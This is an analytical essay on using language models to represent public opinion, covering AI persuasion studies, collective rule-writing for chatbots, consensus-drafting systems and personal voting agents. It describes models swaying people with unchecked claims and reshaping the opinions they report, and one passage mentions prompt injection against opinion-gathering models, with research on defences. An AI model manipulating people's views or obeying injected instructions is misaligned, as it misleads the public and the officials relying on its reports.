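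Finally, they would need to be able to remove the model. The threat of losing office gives a politician a reason to behave well, but removing a model only stops it from doing further harm. Any deterrent would have to work on the developer, through contracts, fines or the courts. Mansbridge suggests relying less on punishment and more on choosing representatives who already want what their voters want. That works for a councillor whom people have known for twenty years, but less well for a model that its developer may replace within months, since the old version's record is a poor guide to the new one. The council could instead let the model's authority expire at the end of the year unless residents renew it.

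All this is feasible for a town but much harder for the populations that technology companies have in mind, which have no electoral roll and no shared government. Facebook once let its users vote on its policies and promised to obey the result if 30 percent took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 of its roughly one billion users voted on a set of changes that included ending these votes. About 88 percent opposed the changes, but Facebook made them anyway because turnout was far below 30 percent. No company could run even this kind of vote for everyone alive.

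Giving the model authority would also change the text it learns from, so a model that was accurate when the town appointed it might not stay accurate for long. Residents now complain online about lorries because the lorries annoy them. Once they knew that a model trained on their comments would choose the route of a road, posting would become a way of voting. Anybody could vote as often as they liked, and the haulage firm could pay for 10,000 comments.

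### A representative that changes the opinions it reports

A model can also influence the residents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much current models can change people's opinions. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

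In the main experiment, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them for about eight hours. In a later experiment, professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

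The models' main advantage seems to have been that they wrote more, about 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A model could therefore change a town's opinion substantially without being accurate.

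These models had instructions to persuade, which an assistant that reports public opinion would not normally have. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. A single conversation probably does little lasting damage to residents' independence of mind. But residents might consult a town's official model every week for years, and this study can't show what effect that would have.

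A model may influence people without arguing with them. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that researchers had set up to favour one side. The participants' writing tended to take the assistant's side, and their own opinions had shifted when they were surveyed later. The review also covers research in which language models polished people's posts and essays. The polished versions were more alike, and it was harder to tell the writer's politics, age or gender from them.

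Sourati and colleagues describe a feedback loop, in which people pick up a model's wording and ideas, publish them, and so supply the text for the next model. They acknowledge that a common style can make it easier for people to understand one another, and that nobody has yet done the long-term studies needed to find out how far people's thinking converges. If the loop is strong, it is a problem for any test of accuracy. Suppose 40 percent of residents support the bypass, but the model reports 60 percent, and each year its reports and explanations close a tenth of the gap between the real figure and the reported one. Support in year n is then:

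support = 60 − 20 × 0.9<sup>n</sup>

After seven years, support passes 50 percent. The model's error has fallen from 20 points to less than 10, although nobody has improved the model. A surveyor who compared its answers with the residents' would conclude that it was getting better at representing them.

Politicians change people's opinions too, and voters expect them to argue for what they believe. But politicians usually argue where their opponents can hear and reply, whereas a model talks to each resident in private. Its developer can also decide which positions it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give the companies that build persuasive models considerable power, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

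A town could at least check whether this was happening. Before making the model available to everyone, the council could offer it to a randomly chosen half of residents for a year and survey both halves at the start and end. If opinion moved towards the model's reports only among the residents who were offered it, the model would be helping to create the views it was supposed to represent.

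## What is gained by asking people directly?

The 125 comments about the bypass could not show whether the town was evenly split or 80 percent in favour. If the council instead asks 50 randomly chosen residents, and they all answer, the number in favour will nearly always be between 18 and 32 in an evenly split town and between 34 and 46 in a town that is 80 percent in favour. These ranges don't overlap, so a short survey can distinguish the two cases, which no amount of extra computing on the comments could do.

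But an ordinary survey loses much of what made web text attractive, such as people's reasons and the ideas that no pollster thought to ask about. Several research teams have tried to combine the advantages of surveys and web text by recruiting people, asking for their opinions, and using language models to process the answers.

### Rules for a chatbot

Written rules are an obvious place for the public to have a say. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on law and AI, argues that people can understand and debate such rules much more easily than the choices of anonymous raters.

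In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to help write rules for an AI model. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the country in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 short statements about how an AI should behave, and could then add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that rules alone couldn't satisfy, such as having the AI report crimes, 275 statements remained.

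Software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement:

score = P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub>

P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> are the estimated shares of each of the two groups that agree with the statement. Suppose the larger group contains two-thirds of the participants. A statement supported by 86 percent of each group scores 0.74. One supported by 99 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller also has 86 percent support overall, but scores only 0.59. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would become a rule.

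*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares partly answers this, because either group can block a statement. But multiplying protects only the groups the software finds. If 5 percent of participants, spread evenly across both groups, reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.90. The researchers also chose the cut-off somewhat arbitrarily, so that the public's rules would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

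They then trained two models that were identical except that one used the public's rules and the other used Anthropic's. In this training, an AI model uses rules such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" to compare possible answers. About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories tested, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

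However, its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the rules about impartiality. A model that follows the public's wishes about chatbots can therefore reproduce the public's opinions less accurately, so anyone who wants a model to represent a population has to decide which of the two they want.

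For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of rules. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

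That 80 percent is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. As OpenAI acknowledges, GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the rules.

At OpenAI, a researcher and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its guidelines on political content but didn't adopt proposals about tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI had a reasonable case for caution, since participants judged individual answers and didn't have to consider whether a permissive rule would help somebody manipulate voters on a large scale. But it didn't check with the participants that the proposed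 changes reflected what they had meant.

### Statements that a group can accept

A council usually needs to know what residents think about a policy, not about a chatbot. In a 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system that helps people who disagree find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that 5,734 people in the UK took part, discussing subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants wrote their opinions, a language model drafted statements for the group, and the model revised a draft after participants criticised it.

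The system chooses between drafts by combining rankings of them using a voting rule devised by Markus Schulze, as Fish, Gölz and colleagues note in *Generative Social Choice*. If one draft would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, Schulze's rule picks it. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule compares their sizes.

Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer and fairer. Their opinions also converged more than in discussions without a mediator. The revised statements mentioned minority criticisms, but opinions tended to move towards the majority's position. This shift alone doesn't show whether the majority had the better arguments or whether people in the minority found it uncomfortable to hold out against a well-written statement that everyone else had accepted.

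Systems that read people's opinions also give them a new way to cheat. A resident asked for her view of the bypass could instead instruct the model to ignore the other side. Programmers call this prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using data from a 2023 British experiment in deliberation. He examined how their success depended on the balance of opinion and the style of argument, and tested ways to make models more resistant.

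A single statement for a divided town may also have to be vague. Fish and colleagues instead use a language model to write a short list of statements, each meant for an equal share of the population. The model predicts how well any statement would express a person's view, based on what that person has written, and writes new statements to suit particular groups of people.

Suppose the council wants five statements for the town's 1,000 adults. The software searches for a statement and a group of 200 residents, chosen so that the person least satisfied with the statement is as satisfied as possible. It assigns the statement to that group, then repeats the search among the remaining 800, and so on until everyone has a statement.

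Fish and colleagues prove that if any 200 residents would all rate some possible statement at least 4 out of 5, this process will give at least one of them a statement they rate at least 4. At the start of the first round in which the software sets aside anyone from that group, all 200 members are still available, so it could pick the statement they all rate at least 4. If it picks a different one, everyone it sets aside in that round, including at least one member of the group, must rate the chosen statement at least 4 too.

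The guarantee covers statements that nobody has thought of yet, which a vote on a fixed list can't do. It also gives large groups their share of the list. If 600 residents accept only statements in favour of the bypass, at least three of the five statements must favour it. With only two, 200 of those residents would be left with statements they reject.

The guarantee is very weak for each individual, though. The process can satisfy it by giving just one of the 200 a statement she rates highly, and 150 residents who agree about everything are guaranteed nothing. The proof also assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement.

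No real model can do that, so Fish and colleagues tested the process on American abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents and used them to produce five statements. They then matched another 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below the middle of the scale. The 2023 version of *Generative Social Choice* reports an earlier trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, in which 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented.

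These results are impressive, especially for abortion, because the raters had not written the opinions the statements drew on. With only 100 raters, though, the 84 percent figure has a margin of error of about seven points. A legislator who read the five statements would understand the range of opinion much better, but would still have to decide what the law should be.

### A personal agent for every citizen

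César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist, has proposed giving each citizen their own software agent to vote on laws for them. In a talk on the idea, he points out that the US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in one two-year Congress, and the Senate more than 3,000, too many for any citizen to study. An agent could learn its owner's politics from her reading, her social media posts or psychological tests. She would choose its prediction method from an open market, check how it voted, and decide whether it should act alone or ask her each time. Hidalgo suggests starting with small trials in places like libraries, with votes that don't count.

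A personal agent differs from a single model that speaks for everybody because its owner controls it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) suggests that an agent could guess its owner's answer to a new question and then ask her whether the guess was right. Her replies would show how far she can trust the agent and how often it needs to consult her.

The 2022 Brazilian experiment gives some idea of how accurate such agents might be. Gudiño-Rosero reports it in his 2026 thesis, in a chapter based on a 2024 paper with Hidalgo and Umberto Grandi. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, or about 33 each. The researchers trained language models on half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model was right 77 percent of the time and three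 others about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

If an agent were right 77 percent of the time and voted on 300 laws, it would vote against its owner's wishes on about 70 of them. A real agent would probably do better, because it would also know how its owner had voted before. These models are several years old, and newer ones may also be more accurate.

The models were more useful for estimating the group's overall preferences. Each policy had a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. The choices of 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the whole group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. The predictions helped less when the sample was larger, adding only 7 to 10 percentage points with a quarter of the volunteers. The whole group was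 only 267 volunteers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would estimate the views of Brazilians in general.

Totals can be accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. They may not cancel if a model predicts some people's choices more accurately than others', and all six models in the experiment were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people. Suppose 45 percent of the town supports the bypass and 55 percent opposes it. If the agents misread 10 percent of supporters and 30 percent of opponents, the bypass will win with 57 percent of the vote, even though most of the town opposes it and 79 percent of the agents voted as their owners wanted.

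Better models might fix this, but other objections have little to do with accuracy. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, supports a similar scheme but sees something close to a paradox in it, since leaders would have to willingly give up their own power to set it up. AI Frontiers raises a concern similar to Lazar and Manuali's. People form their preferences by discussing and debating, and if their agents did that for them, they might start to accept the agents' account of what they believe.

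### What participants gain

Huang and colleagues told participants that their statements would help to train a chatbot, so people could choose their words with that in mind. The resident who complained about lorries in 2013 could not. But only the people who took part, about 1,000 Americans, consented to help write the rules, and their consent gave them no authority over other Americans.

If researchers publish their rule for combining answers, participants and critics can also argue about it. Huang and colleagues released their data and calculations, so anyone can try a different cut-off and see which statements would have made the list. Arrow's theorem means that every rule for combining rankings has some fault, but critics can identify it if the rule is published. OpenAI also released its data, but nobody outside the company can repeat the internal review used to decide which changes to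 make.

The methods differ most in whether people can correct the result. The Habermas Machine's participants criticised a draft before seeing the final version, and anyone who owned one of Hidalgo's agents could overrule it. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on one another's statements, but researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. If a model trained on web text misreports what the town wants, a resident can post a correction, but she can't make the developer use it.

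### Who is asked, and who has to listen

Altman's imagined AI that talks with everybody would extend these methods from a thousand people to billions. That might be unnecessary, because a random sample of a thousand people can estimate the opinion of a country, or of the whole world, to within about three percentage points. But the samples so far haven't been random. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people, and all participants had to read English.

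Huang and colleagues excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this restriction had produced poor data. They assumed the exclusion wouldn't bias the sample much, but they cite a survey from March 2023 in which only 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. The people left out were probably also less likely to have written about AI online. Using AI to run a discussion may also keep some people away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI helped to run it, particularly if they were sceptical about AI.

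Organisers also choose the questions. When OpenAI called for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI, its example questions included when an AI should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. Henry Farrell observes in Programmable Mutter that such exercises leave out the matters most important to the companies' profits, such as who decides when to release a new model and who gets the money. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could at least propose their own rules, but anyone who thought Anthropic shouldn't build the chatbot at all could not express that as a rule for the chatbot to follow.

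The company doesn't have to act on the answers either. OpenAI said in its call that the experiments were not intended to be binding, at least for the time being. Farrell points out that nobody in such a group has a mandate from the public or has to answer to it. By the time other people hear what the group decided, its members have usually gone home. In Pitkin's terms, the group resembles the public but has no authority to act for it, so a company can ignore any conclusion it finds inconvenient. OpenAI changed its Model Spec after its survey, but the company decided which changes to make.

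Farrell objects more broadly to relying on small, representative groups that meet to deliberate. He argues that real democracy is a struggle over power and resources, and that its great achievement is to keep this struggle peaceful and sometimes produce good policy. People carry it on through parties, unions, churches and campaigns that last for years. A temporary group of strangers who exchange views politely leaves most of this out.

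ISAIAH, a political coalition in Minnesota, illustrates what such a group would miss. Its members include churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural campaigners. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim members and some rural members supported the decision. The coalition's leaders had been meeting regularly for years, and after difficult discussions kept it together. The next year, it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. A good list of five statements could have described the members' views on abortion accurately, but it would not have given them a reason to stay in the coalition.

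This is a strong argument against replacing parties and campaigns with panels and language models, but a much weaker one against using these methods within them. A coalition like ISAIAH could use a model to draft a statement that its members might all sign, and they would still have to negotiate over it and live with the result.

### The web text underneath

Asking people directly doesn't remove the influence of web text, because the models that process their answers learned from it. Huang and colleagues gave both of their models the same pretraining data. They also included each rule independently, without specifying how to resolve conflicts between them. When a user asks a question where honesty and kindness conflict, the public's rules may require both, and the model will rely on what it learned elsewhere to choose between them.

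If a resident writes two sentences about the lorries, a model has to predict from them how she would rate a new statement about the meadows. It will probably draw on what people who write like her have said online, and if few people like her have written anything, the prediction may be poor. Fish and colleagues checked for such errors by asking another 100 people to rate the finished statements. A council that used any of these methods would need to run a similar check and include residents who rarely write.
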